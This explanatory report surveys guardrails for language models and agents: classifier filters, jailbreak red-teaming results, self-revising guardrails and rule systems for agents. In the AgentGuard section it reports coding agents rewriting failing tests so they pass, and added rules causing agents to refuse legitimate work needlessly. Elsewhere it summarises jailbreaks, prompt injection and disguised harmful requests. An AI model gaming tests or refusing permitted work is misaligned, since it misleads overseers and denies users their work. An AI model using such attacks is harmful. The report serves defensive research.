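*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how engineers build the guardrails of the same name at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. People first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The version on chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers for every category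 on the list. Further steps translate and paraphrase these examples, and rewrite some of them as *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Finally, the engineers fine-tune two language models on the examples, one to classify users' messages and one to classify the guarded model's replies.

The second classifier works while the reply is still being written. After each token (a word or part of a word) at position t, it outputs a score p_t, its estimate of the probability that the finished reply will be harmful. The system stops the reply as soon as a score exceeds a threshold τ, so a reply gets through only if

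max over t of p_t ≤ τ.

In practice, this inequality determines what the model may say. The constitution affects the outcome only through the examples, and the engineers can change the outcome by adjusting τ without editing the constitution.

Sharma and colleagues chose the two classifiers' thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts within three limits on false alarms. For example, the false alarm rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, could rise by at most half a percentage point. They therefore set the tolerance for false alarms in advance and accepted the resulting miss rate.

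A guardrail is obedient, in the sense of the first section, if the system blocks whatever scores above the threshold. This depends mostly on ordinary software quality, but it can fail. One tester seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question, until the researchers discovered that a programming error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised its flag. The other difficulties in this section concern coverage and false alarms.

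### What the 2025 and 2026 figures measured

The first system in the 2025 paper was a strict prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and estimates that 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. They sought a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. Nobody found one that worked on all ten test questions, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

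The better-known figures come from a later system whose constitution covered only chemical weapons. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improved method to the prototype's broader subject, the false alarm rate was about 1.74%, so the 0.38-point figure depends on the narrow topic.

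Anthropic then opened a demonstration on chemical weapons to the public for a week. It withstood attacks for five days, but by the end of the week four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the question, because some harmful replies look harmless on their own. The new classifier was safer but took 50% more compute to run, so the paper put a filter that needs much less compute in front of it. This filter is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that the guarded model computes internally as it writes. The probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to the classifier. For escalated exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score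 plus 0.45 times the classifier's. A false alarm from the probe only triggers a second check, so the probe can have a much higher false-alarm rate than a filter that blocks directly.

The guardrail's probe is fitted to the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so engineers have to refit it for the next model even if the constitution stays the same.

| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
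| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers, in 5,000 conversations | 0.05% of all queries, over one month |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Attacks by people | Over 3,000 hours, on the stricter prototype | 1,736 hours, about 198,000 attempts |

The two refusal figures are not directly comparable, because the older one is an increase over an unguarded model, while the newer one is the share of queries flagged in a shadow deployment. In a shadow deployment, a new system scores live traffic alongside the one in use. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop from the older figure to the newer one. But Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design and measured 0.073% for it, and the drop from that figure is about a third. Two of their intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but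 needed far more compute.

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while the paper counts all flagged queries, including any that were harmful. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the figure is roughly an upper limit on the false alarm rate, but it doesn't measure the miss rate.

The evidence on missed attacks comes from testers who tried to get past the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtains reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the rebuilt older system and one in 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the older system's rate, they would have found between three and four in 198,000 attempts. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, there would still be about a 15% chance that at most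 one of the 14 vulnerabilities would be in the newer one. The result suggests that the newer system is safer, but a single vulnerability is too few to establish by how much.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Testers in the paid programme also found none for an intermediate design, but experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. Hours of unsuccessful attack therefore show only how hard a system is to break for the people who tried, with the tools they used.

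### Revising the text and refitting the classifier

People can change how a filter behaves by editing its written constitution. Anthropic did this in August 2026 for Claude Fable 5, which it had released in June with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. When the classifier flags content, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the constitution over several weeks to specify harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. Staff then produced new training data from the revised text, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful content and dual-use content, which could serve either research or weapons.

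In Anthropic's testing, the revision cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Part of the drop comes from a change in what the company wanted to block and part from a classifier that follows the text more closely, but the announcement doesn't separate the two or give a miss rate from before or after the change. When a stronger version of the model appeared in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeated the 85% figure and reported roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Both figures measure how often the filter intervenes, which would also fall if the filter missed more of what it should block.

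In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

According to the same announcement, Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. The margin causes more false alarms but helps the classifiers catch more harmful requests, since a classifier that slightly misjudges where the forbidden requests begin is more likely to make mistakes on requests in the margin than on forbidden ones. A policy that Anthropic published in July 2026 divides cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. The classifiers are meant to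 block the two most dangerous categories, and they also block a large fraction of the third, low-risk dual use, as a margin.

The intended constraint can depend on the model behind the filter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September model, cites the model's greater hacking ability as the reason for keeping a wider margin. The constraint can also depend on other companies' models, because the July policy forbids finding software flaws that other widely available models could not find. As those models improve, the policy forbids less, even if nobody edits its text or retrains the classifier.

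### A guardrail revised from its own traffic

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that since April 2026 has handled most updates to a guardrail sold by Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen. The guardrail is a small language model (1.7 billion parameters) that labels each conversation harmful or harmless. The revisions start from messages that the guardrail got wrong. Two of the authors work at Sangfor and the first author did the work as an intern, so the results come from people with an interest in the product.

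A round of revision begins with one of two kinds of failure. In the first, attackers disguise familiar harmful requests in a new form. Sangfor's security team collects these techniques from customer reports, its own attack exercises, research papers and online forums. In the second, the wording is ordinary but the subject is new to the guardrail. Customers report most of these failures. For example, a bank noticed that requests for help with gambling were getting through.

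A statistical signal is used to find new subjects that nobody has reported. It converts each conversation into a vector that represents its meaning and computes the vector's average distance from the ten most similar training examples. It keeps conversations that are further away than 99% of the training examples are from one another, and groups similar ones together. The security team reviews groups of at least 30 and decides whether they represent a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise.

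A round starts only after the security team confirms the failure. The team also writes a description of the failure, with at least 30 examples and a statement of where the boundary between harmful and harmless requests lies. For gambling, a request is harmful if it advances gambling, for example by coaching someone to bet, and harmless if it discusses gambling as a social problem or for regulation. This takes about two hours. Ming and colleagues keep this step because it makes it harder for outsiders to corrupt the guardrail with misleading traffic.

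Several language models then write about 4,000 new examples, half of them harmful and half harmless, in both Chinese and English if the threat exists in both. If the threat is a new disguise, the models apply it to requests that already have labels, including harmless ones, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to treat the disguise as harmful. If the threat is a new subject, all the harmless examples concern that subject too, because a guardrail trained to separate gambling tips from cooking questions could succeed by blocking every mention of gambling.

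Another model checks each example's format and label against the security team's description, then checks whether the batch has the right mix. Faulty examples go back for repair. The generator and the checker use the same description, so if the security team drew the boundary in the wrong place, the checker would approve examples that repeat the mistake.

### Errors that lean one way

Sangfor selects training examples according to the mistakes that the deployed guardrail makes. It does this because Ming and colleagues found that old versions made mostly one kind of mistake on each new threat, and that the kind depended on the threat.

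| New threat | Miss rate, original version | False alarm rate, original version |
|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 57.4% | 17.8% |
| Harmful requests framed as role-play | 2.6% | 66.9% |

The guardrail caught only 42.6% of harmful requests about gambling. It caught nearly all harmful role-play requests, but it also blocked two thirds of the harmless ones. Adjusting a single threshold could not fix both problems, because the guardrail had to become stricter about gambling and more lenient about role-play.

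Sangfor built its test sets from harmful messages that the guardrail had let through and harmless ones that it had wrongly blocked, and its staff wrote extra harmless cases where there were too few. Testing a filter on its own mistakes makes it look worse than it is in everyday use, so the exact rates don't describe ordinary traffic. This account of the test sets can't be complete, since the original version got 97% of the harmful role-play cases right, but it is a reason to treat the size of the imbalance with caution.

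To select the examples, the system runs the deployed guardrail eight times on each one. An example counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong at least once or if the guardrail's average confidence is 80% or less. The system keeps every hard example. It also keeps one easy example for every four hard ones on the side the guardrail handles badly, and one for every two on the side it handles well.

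In the gambling round, the published totals imply about 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. Adding 380 and 280 easy examples brings the final set to 1,900 harmful and 840 harmless, a ratio of more than two to one. Training on the hard examples alone, at a ratio of 2.7 to one, produced a worse guardrail, with a false alarm rate of 8.8% compared with 1.5% for the final set. Swapping the two ratios gave a false alarm rate of 8.0%.

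The selected set has a much smaller advantage over using all 4,000 examples. On the 756 gambling test cases, it led to seven fewer misses and two fewer false alarms, and on role-play the two methods were practically tied. The main benefit of selection is that it requires about a third fewer examples, a saving that accumulates because each new version trains on the selected examples from all earlier rounds.

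Each version is also trained from the same base model, which has had no safety training, so a failed round does not affect the next version. Mistakes in the training data do persist, however. If the security team later changes its definition of gambling assistance, examples with the old labels stay in the collection until somebody finds and corrects them.

### The release rule

The system decides whether to release a new version by its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms in one number:

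F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms).

A perfect filter scores 100%. After training, the rule works as follows.

- **Below 90 on the new threat:** the system generates new data and tries again.
- **At least 95 on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points:** the new version is ready for release.
- **Anything else:** the system runs an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which penalises misses more heavily than false alarms, and tests the result again.

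After a second failure, the threat goes to the security team. The extra training stage ran in two of the six published rounds. It raised the role-play score from 93.5 to 98.4.

F1 depends heavily on the ratio of harmful to harmless cases in the test set. The original version scored 84 on role-play despite 33 misses and 430 false alarms, because the test set contained about twice as many harmful cases as harmless ones. The version that Sangfor released for this threat missed 2.3% of the harmful cases and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones. If only 1% of role-play messages in service were harmful, as in the first section's example, this version would block about 169 harmless messages for every 98 harmful ones, and its F1 would be about 53. A filter can therefore score 95 on Sangfor's test set even if most of the messages it blocks in service are harmless.

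The rule compares each new version only with the one before it, so several small losses could add up. The section on testing revisions discusses this problem.

### Results over six versions

Ming and colleagues follow the guardrail from version 0, which Sangfor released on 30 March 2026, to version 6. They compare it with AdaptiveGuard, another guardrail that updates itself. The table gives F1 scores.

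| Threat | Harmful / harmless test cases | Version 0 | Version 6 | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 1,039 / 898 | 72.7 | 96.2 | 93.6 |
| False claims about territory | 2,034 / 1,795 | 21.6 | 99.1 | 18.8 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 128 / 56 | 61.0 | 99.2 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | 357 / 399 | 52.4 | 98.2 | 86.4 |
| Role-play framing | 1,260 / 643 | 84.1 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
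| Requests in mathematical notation | 413 / 497 | 58.0 | 97.0 | 92.5 |

The guardrail kept its general ability in the process. Its average score on six public test sets rose slightly, from 85.3 to 86.8, although its score on one set fell by four points between versions 3 and 4 before partly recovering. The release rule does not use these public sets.

To check whether the gains extended beyond Sangfor's own traffic, the researchers also tested version 6 on three sets of attacks from other groups' published work. Its F1 scores were 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4. These sets contain only harmful cases, so false alarms are impossible and F1 is higher than the share of attacks caught. The scores correspond to miss rates of about 11%, 6% and 14%, which are clearly better than version 0's but worse than those on Sangfor's own data.

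A round takes about 16 hours, or 24 with the extra training stage, compared with 40 to 90 hours when the security team did the work by hand. From April to June 2026, 15 new threats required an update, and for 14 of them the system produced a version that passed the release rule. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, where the models that write the examples were weak. Ming and colleagues don't report how many attacks of each kind got through afterwards. The system handles only single requests or single exchanges, so it can't learn from harm that emerges over a longer conversation.

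### What a filter has to notice before it can learn

AdaptiveGuard's two lowest scores come from the way it decides when to learn. The guardrail measures how far each message lies from the harmful and harmless messages it was trained on (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025). If a message is unusually far from both, the guardrail treats it as a possible new attack and adjusts a small part of its network without human confirmation. In a simulation with ten known kinds of attack, it detected unfamiliar attacks with an F1 of 96% and typically needed only two updates to reach its best performance on a new kind. After these updates, it still scored about 85% on ordinary messages, compared with 80% when the researchers retrained the whole network.

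The simulation favoured the method because every message used for the updates was a real attack that the detector had correctly identified. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the guardrail would learn from a harmless message that merely looked strange. When Yang and colleagues updated a single guardrail on all ten attacks in sequence, they tested it on each attack right after training on it. They did not retest it at the end to see whether it still blocked the first ones.

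Ming and colleagues found a different weakness in AdaptiveGuard, which adapts only to threats that its detector flags as unusual. The detector never flagged dangerous safety advice or false claims about territory, because they look like ordinary text, and it flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples of the other four threats. To give AdaptiveGuard the best chance, the researchers then trained it on all the examples, but it still scored below Sangfor's system on all six threats. The comparison used Sangfor's data and test sets, which favours Sangfor, but on any data, a detector that looks for unusual messages will miss harmful ones that look ordinary.

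Developers can cover a new threat without retraining the entire network. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes a separate classifier for each kind of threat and a router that sends each message to the right one. When a new threat appears, developers train one more classifier and update the router, leaving the existing classifiers unchanged. This avoids the work of full retraining and keeps the old classifiers from losing accuracy on earlier threats, but a change to the router can still send a familiar message to the wrong classifier. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) mostly leaves the classifier alone and refines a readable list of permitted and forbidden intents. Its production data can prompt an investigation but never automatically changes the active policy.

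## How are explicit rules revised from deployment feedback?

Developers can also correct a guardrail without changing its model's weights, by adding, changing or deleting rules in a readable list that the model works with. Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Gym*, a Google Cloud framework for correcting agents in service, that such corrections take effect immediately and that people can read, edit and undo them. Retraining a network, as Sangfor does, takes longer, and people can't read the resulting weights.

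### Rules that a model reads and rules that a program runs

If the system stores a rule such as "do not send confidential files outside the company" as a sentence, a language model reads it together with the agent's proposed action and judges whether it applies. The model may recognise a salary list as confidential even if nobody has labelled it. It may also judge the same case differently depending on which other rules are in its prompt.

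If the system stores the rule as a program, the program checks two fields, the file's sensitivity and the recipient's affiliation, and the same entries always give the same answer. The drawback is that something has to fill in the fields first.

The difference between written policies and executable rules matters more when rules interact. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models that apply written policies, includes exceptions that waive another rule in some contexts and conditional rules that add a requirement only in certain contexts. A language model has to work out which rule takes precedence each time it reads them. If the rules are executable, a program can check them for conflicts before deployment.

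*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system that revises rules written in ordinary language. It stores safety checks, such as confirming, before moving a file, that the move won't overwrite another one. When an agent proposes an action, a language model retrieves the checks stored for similar actions and revises them, merges them or adds new ones. A second copy of the model carries out the checks, sometimes with a software tool, and deletes any it classifies as redundant, incorrect or obstructive.

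In a test on computer-operating agents, AGrail using Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped every prompt injection (an instruction planted in material the agent reads) but also blocked about 4% of harmless actions. Attacks that hid malicious elements in web pages still succeeded 17% of the time on average. The system can delete a safety check based only on the second model's assessment, with no minimum amount of evidence.

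### Broad policies and local exceptions

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) keeps the guardrail model fixed and learns from occasional user reports of wrong decisions. At the end of each day, a stronger language model turns the new reports into at most three broad policies, each with a recommendation to allow or refuse. One policy from the experiments permits people in confidential roles to share general or public information. When a new case arrives, the system retrieves the policies closest to it in meaning and adds them to the guardrail's prompt.

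Broad policies fail where similar cases have different right answers. In one group of cases from the experiments, telling someone that a man had attended a public lecture was appropriate if the lecture was ordinary but inappropriate if it involved a fringe group with radical beliefs. LiSA looks for groups of similar cases with different right answers and writes narrow rules for each group that specify the features on which the cases differ.

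It adds exceptions only there because that is where they can reduce errors. If 90% of the cases under a broad policy should be allowed and 10% refused, the best single answer is to allow them all, which is wrong 10% of the time. Exceptions can remove at most those errors. If every case has the same right answer, exceptions can't improve on giving that answer every time.

LiSA also counts the cases that support each broad policy (s) and those that contradict it (c). It initially treats every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely for the policy, then uses the counts to update this to a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution. It uses the policy only if this distribution gives at least a 95% probability that the accuracy is above 0.55.

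A policy with one supporting case has a perfect record, but its quantile is only 0.22. Five supporting cases without a contradiction give a quantile of 0.61, which is enough to qualify. A policy with one contradiction needs about seven supporting cases. Policies that fall short stay in memory and can qualify later.

Each day's update rebuilds the memory instead of just adding to it. The system merges policies that mean nearly the same thing and rewrites the local exceptions from scratch, because a new report can show that an old policy was redundant or too broad.

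Kim, Miculicich and colleagues simulated five to ten days of operation on three benchmarks about privacy and harmful agent behaviour. The table gives average F1 scores on the last day, where 1 is perfect.

| Version | Correct reports | 20% of reports mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail without adaptation | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |
| LiSA without the evidence requirement | 0.959 | 0.854 |

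The evidence requirement made little difference to the average when all reports were correct, but it prevented most of the loss when some were wrong. Removing the local exceptions lowered the score to 0.931 even with correct reports.

A new policy's count of supporting cases can include unrelated reports, because it starts with one case for every report from that day with the same right answer. If users report five wrong refusals on unrelated subjects, each new policy that recommends allowing something starts with five supporting cases and immediately meets the evidence requirement. The local exceptions don't have to meet that requirement, and one mislabelled report is enough to make a group look mixed. The guardrail model receives the counts for each exception and has to determine how much weight to give that exception.

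### Rules from faulty coding runs

Dai and Wang (2027), in *AgentGuard*, derive rules from records of software agents that misbehaved. They started with 461 documented failures from 282 programming tasks. In a typical failure, a user asks an agent to fix a bug without changing the tests, and the agent rewrites the failing test so that it passes. The resulting rule has five parts:

- **When:** the task requires a fix to the source code, and a test exposes the bug.
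- **Do not:** change the test to get around the failure.
- **Unless:** the task explicitly asks for a correction to the test.
- **Instead:** fix the code and run the test again.
- **Apply at:** project changes and validation.

Each failure produces one finding, and the system reduces the 461 findings to 15 rules. It merges two rules if they forbid the same action under compatible conditions and prescribe the same response. It merges a specific rule into a general one only if the general rule covers the same cases without restricting additional legitimate work, and the general rule keeps the specific rule's exceptions. If two rules prescribe different responses to what looks like the same action, the system keeps them separate or makes their conditions more precise. It links every rule to the failures that led to it, so a reviewer can check why the rule exists.

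Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 other tasks, each containing a trap such as an unsafe request or a missing file. Claude Code, a coding agent, attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without them.

| Outcome | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Run contains abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Agent handles the trap correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Agent unnecessarily refuses or drops legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
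| Whole task succeeds | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Every task contained a trap, so these rates don't describe ordinary programming work. The reviewers could also see which runs used the rules, and this may have influenced their judgements.

AgentGuard has the agent read the relevant rules before it starts work. Because AgentGuard doesn't intercept any actions, the agent can still break the rules, and AgentGuard isn't a safety filter in this report's sense. In 33 of the 100 tasks, abnormal behaviour occurred both with and without the rules.

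The unnecessary refusals may be partly due to the data. Sangfor trains its classifier on both harmful examples and harmless ones about the same subjects, but AgentGuard builds its rules only from failures. Records of failures show where a rule is needed but contain little evidence about where it would block legitimate work.

### Typed events, conflicts and regressions

No program can reliably tell whether two rules written in natural language contradict each other. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich et al., 2026) therefore uses executable rules and lets the language model only propose changes. Several of the researchers also worked on LiSA.

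A language model called the parser first converts each agent action into an event with eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool. The parser chooses entries from fixed lists and enters "unknown" if the record doesn't determine the entry. A rule r consists of a condition, which lists permitted or excluded entries for some fields, and a decision d_r to allow or refuse. The rule's scope is the set of events that satisfy its condition. If an event is outside the scope of every rule, the policy abstains and a fallback, such as another language model, decides.

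Two rules r and r′ conflict if they make opposite decisions and their scopes overlap:

d_r ≠ d_r′ and Scope(r) ∩ Scope(r′) ≠ ∅.

Suppose rule A refuses an action if the data are confidential and the recipient is external, and rule B allows it if the sender is authorized. The rules conflict when an authorized employee sends a confidential contract to an outside lawyer, because both apply. The verifier, an ordinary program, can find this conflict even if no such event has occurred. Conditions only list the values a field may have, so two rules overlap unless they both restrict the same field and have no listed value for it in common. The verifier rejects the policy and returns an event that falls under both rules to the language model, which can use it to write a better proposal.

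The engineers could resolve the conflict by applying rule A only when the sender's authorization is not "granted". The rule would then also apply when authorization is "unknown", which is cautious because rule A is a refusal rule. The same wording is dangerous in a rule that gives permission. For example, a rule that allows any data not marked "confidential" also allows data of unknown sensitivity, unless its author explicitly excludes "unknown".

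A regression is an event that the old policy decided correctly and the new policy doesn't. If G(e) is a policy's decision on event e and y is the right answer, then

G_old(e) = y but G_new(e) ≠ y.

VEPA also counts an event as a regression if the new policy abstains on it.

### How the search chooses a revision

After each batch of feedback, VEPA separates the labelled events that the current policy got right from those it got wrong or left undecided. The language model then proposes a patch, which can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules. The verifier rejects any patched policy that contains an invalid rule or a conflict.

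Each remaining candidate gets two scores. The repair score is its F1 on the old policy's failures, and the preservation score is its F1 on the events that the old policy got right. Each score averages the F1 for "allow" and the F1 for "refuse". The search drops a candidate only if another is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. It uses the survivors as starting points for further patches, up to 30 in total, and favours survivors whose decisions differ most from the rest.

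At the end, VEPA picks the candidate whose lower score is highest. For example, suppose three candidates remain.

| Candidate | Repair | Preservation | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

VEPA selects candidate 2, although candidate 3 breaks fewer old decisions. It rejects any policy with a conflict but can accept one with regressions. The old policy has a repair score of zero because it repairs none of its own failures. Any valid patch that repairs at least one failure and preserves at least one old decision therefore ranks above the old policy, however many other decisions it breaks.

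In a test on a mixture of three benchmarks, 3.8% of previously correct decisions became wrong, compared with 8.5% for LiSA and 7.5% for AGrail. An operator who must keep particular refusals would have to make them a hard requirement, like the absence of conflicts.

### When a rule takes effect

A rule can pass the verifier even if it is based on only two or three events. VEPA therefore keeps all verified rules but makes decisions using only those with enough evidence. It selects these rules by estimating q, the probability that a rule's decision is wrong for an event within its scope.

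With a uniform prior, s supporting events and c contradicting ones, q follows a Beta(1 + c, 1 + s) distribution. The rule becomes active if an upper quantile of this distribution is no higher than a chosen limit. Without contradictions, the 95% quantile is

1 − 0.05^(1/(s + 1)).

Suppose the operator uses this quantile with a limit of 0.10.

| Supporting events | Contradicting events | 95% quantile of the error rate | Status |
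|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.133 | Inactive |
| 30 | 0 | 0.092 | Active |
| 30 | 1 | 0.140 | Inactive |
| 44 | 1 | 0.099 | Active |

A VEPA rule with no contradictions needs 28 supporting events to become active. If a single contradiction occurs after 30 supporting events, the rule is deactivated and needs 14 more to become active again. LiSA's threshold is much lower, equivalent to a limit of 0.45 on the same quantile. But a LiSA policy is only advice that the model can disregard, whereas an active VEPA rule determines the outcome.

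If a patch changes a rule, VEPA discards the rule's old counts, starts again from the uniform prior, and counts all stored events that fall within its new scope.

Nguyen and colleagues used more lenient settings in their experiments than in this example. They applied a limit of 0.05 to the median instead of the 95% quantile, so that rules could take effect with little feedback. A rule can then take effect after 13 supporting events without a contradiction. With 13 events, the 95% quantile is still 0.19, and there is nearly an even chance that the true error rate exceeds the limit. Applying the same limit to the 95% quantile would require 58 supporting events.

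The counts are also inflated because VEPA uses the same evidence twice. The language model writes a rule to fit certain events, and the system then counts those events as support for the rule. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest counting only events that were set aside beforehand or that arrive after the rule is written. Rules would then take longer to become active.

### VEPA's results

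The experiments replayed recorded agent behaviour in batches. Each system judged a batch, and then the researchers revealed the right answers for half of it. By the last batch, VEPA's active rules decided roughly 80% of events on the benchmark ASSEBench-Safety, 88% on ATBench and 89% on ASSEBench-Security. Nguyen and colleagues call this share coverage, but it doesn't measure coverage in the first section's sense, which is whether the rules forbid everything they should.

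On the events that its rules decided, VEPA scored an F1 of 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety, 0.02 above the best alternative, and 0.76 on ATBench, 0.09 above the best alternative there. It also had the highest F1 on ASSEBench-Security. The data sets contain similar numbers of safe and unsafe cases, so at an F1 of 0.81 roughly one decision in five was wrong. That error rate is far higher than one would expect from the 5% limit for activating a rule, and the double use of evidence is a likely reason.

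On the mixture of all three benchmarks, VEPA scored 0.86, LiSA 0.80 and AGrail 0.78. When the researchers flipped 10% of the revealed labels at random, VEPA scored 0.81, AGrail 0.77 and LiSA 0.76. These comparisons include only events that VEPA's rules decided, which may favour VEPA. But VEPA also came first on the full mixture when a language model decided the remaining events.

Removing the verifier lowered the F1 by 0.13, much more than any other change, while removing the evidence requirement lowered it by only 0.03. The test counted every abstention as an error, which favored activating all verified rules at once because that left fewer events undecided, but doing so still produced a worse result.

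### Where VEPA's guarantee begins

VEPA guarantees that its active rules never conflict and that the same rules always produce the same decision for the same event. These guarantees apply only after the parser has filled in the fields. If a misleading document causes the parser to record an external recipient as internal, rule A won't apply, and the program will make the same wrong decision every time it receives that event.

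Rules that don't conflict aren't necessarily correct either. For example, a policy whose only rule allows everything has no conflicts. Once the parser has produced an event, VEPA provides strong evidence of obedience, as the first section defines it. But whether the rules match the intended constraint depends on the labels, which may be wrong or come from an attacker, as the section on drift explains.

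The fixed list of fields also limits what VEPA can learn. VEPA can handle a new attack that appears as a new combination of existing entries. But if the decisive fact, such as how many messages the agent has already sent that day, has no field, no patch can express the rule until engineers add one.

### Rule memories that only grow

*REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses executable rules, but never removes one. The system chooses manoeuvres, such as braking or changing lanes, for a simulated car. If the stored rules cover the situation well enough, it uses them. Otherwise, a language model proposes a new rule, and a learned model of the traffic predicts what would happen over the next few steps. The system stores the rule if the rule's conditions hold throughout the prediction.

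This test suits a rule that permits a lane change if the gap is over 30 metres and a collision is more than 5 seconds away, because those conditions should continue to hold. Applied literally, it works badly for a rule that orders braking when a collision is less than 2 seconds away. If the braking works, the condition stops holding and the system rejects the rule.

During 1,000 simulated highway episodes, the memory grew from 88 rules to 145. The share of decisions that required the language model fell from 70% in the first quarter of the episodes to 13% in the last quarter. The car collided in 5.7% of episodes, compared with 9.6% when it used only the original 88 rules. The researchers judged 54 of the 57 new rules to be consistent with driving guidelines. The other three were too specific and never applied again.

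When the language model proposes a rule that is already stored, REINS averages the old and new confidence values. A rule with a confidence of 0.9 that the model proposes again at 0.5 drops to 0.7. The formula doesn't include driving outcomes, so a rule doesn't lose confidence when it leads to bad driving.

As another safeguard, REINS predicts the outcome of each action before carrying it out. But it uses the same traffic model for this check as for accepting new rules. If the car's brakes wear, both checks will still use the old stopping distance. Cui and colleagues leave updating the model to future work. Their argument that the language model becomes less and less necessary also depends on the mix of traffic situations staying the same.

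Other systems can deactivate a rule but keep its text for reference. In *SkillCycle* (2026), an agent in a simulated household succeeded 15 times without one task rule and nine times with it, so the system deactivated the rule. VEPA can deactivate a rule when contradictions accumulate, or delete it through a patch.

VEPA can be slow to withdraw a rule, however, because it keeps all its old evidence. Suppose 500 events support a rule and none contradict it, and the company then changes what it wants to forbid. With a 95% quantile and a limit of 0.10, the rule stays active until about 43 labelled events have contradicted it. A patch could remove the rule sooner, but the search would count the 500 old decisions as regressions until somebody relabelled or removed them.

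## What happens to a safety proof when the constraint changes during operation?

When VEPA replaces a rule, the new rule applies to the agent's next action. A moving machine is harder to switch to a new constraint because its position and speed carry over. Even if it obeyed the old constraint perfectly, it may be unable to obey the new one, as with the wet-road revision in the first section.

### Control invariance

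Schoellig and colleagues point out that a system that satisfies a constraint now may be unable to satisfy it later. Proofs of lasting safety therefore use a *control invariant* set, in which every state has some available action that keeps the system in the set. If the set contains no forbidden states, a system that starts in it can stay safe forever.

For the braking car from the first section, with maximum braking a = 5 m/s², the states with d ≥ v²/(2a) form a control invariant set. Under full braking, the distance d to the wall shrinks at the rate v, and so does the stopping distance v²/(2a), because the speed falls at the rate a. The margin d − v²/(2a) therefore stays constant until the car stops, so a car that starts in the set stays in it. The set of all states at least 1 metre from the wall isn't control invariant, because it includes states in which the car is moving too fast to stop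 before leaving the set.

The *viability kernel* is the largest control invariant set that contains no forbidden states. The empty set is also control invariant, since it has no states to check, so a proof of invariance alone doesn't show that the system can do anything useful.

### The changeover condition

A safety proof of this kind shows three things: the system starts in the set, some action can always keep it there, and the set contains no forbidden states. Suppose a revision requires the car to stay at least 2 metres from the wall. Some action can still keep the car in the old set, because the brakes haven't changed. But the proof fails because that set now contains forbidden states, such as the car being parked half a metre from the wall.

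Engineers can compute a new set, d ≥ 2 + v²/(2a), and prove the second and third parts for it in advance, but not the first, which depends on where the car is when the revision takes effect.

Let S_old and S_new be the control invariant sets for the old and new constraints, and let the new filter take over at time T. If the state at T lies in S_new, the system obeys the old constraint before T and the new one from T onwards. Until T, the old filter keeps the system in S_old, which contains no state that the old constraint forbids. From T onwards, the new filter allows only actions that keep the system in S_new, which contains no state that the new constraint forbids. Such an action exists at every state in S_new because the set is control invariant.

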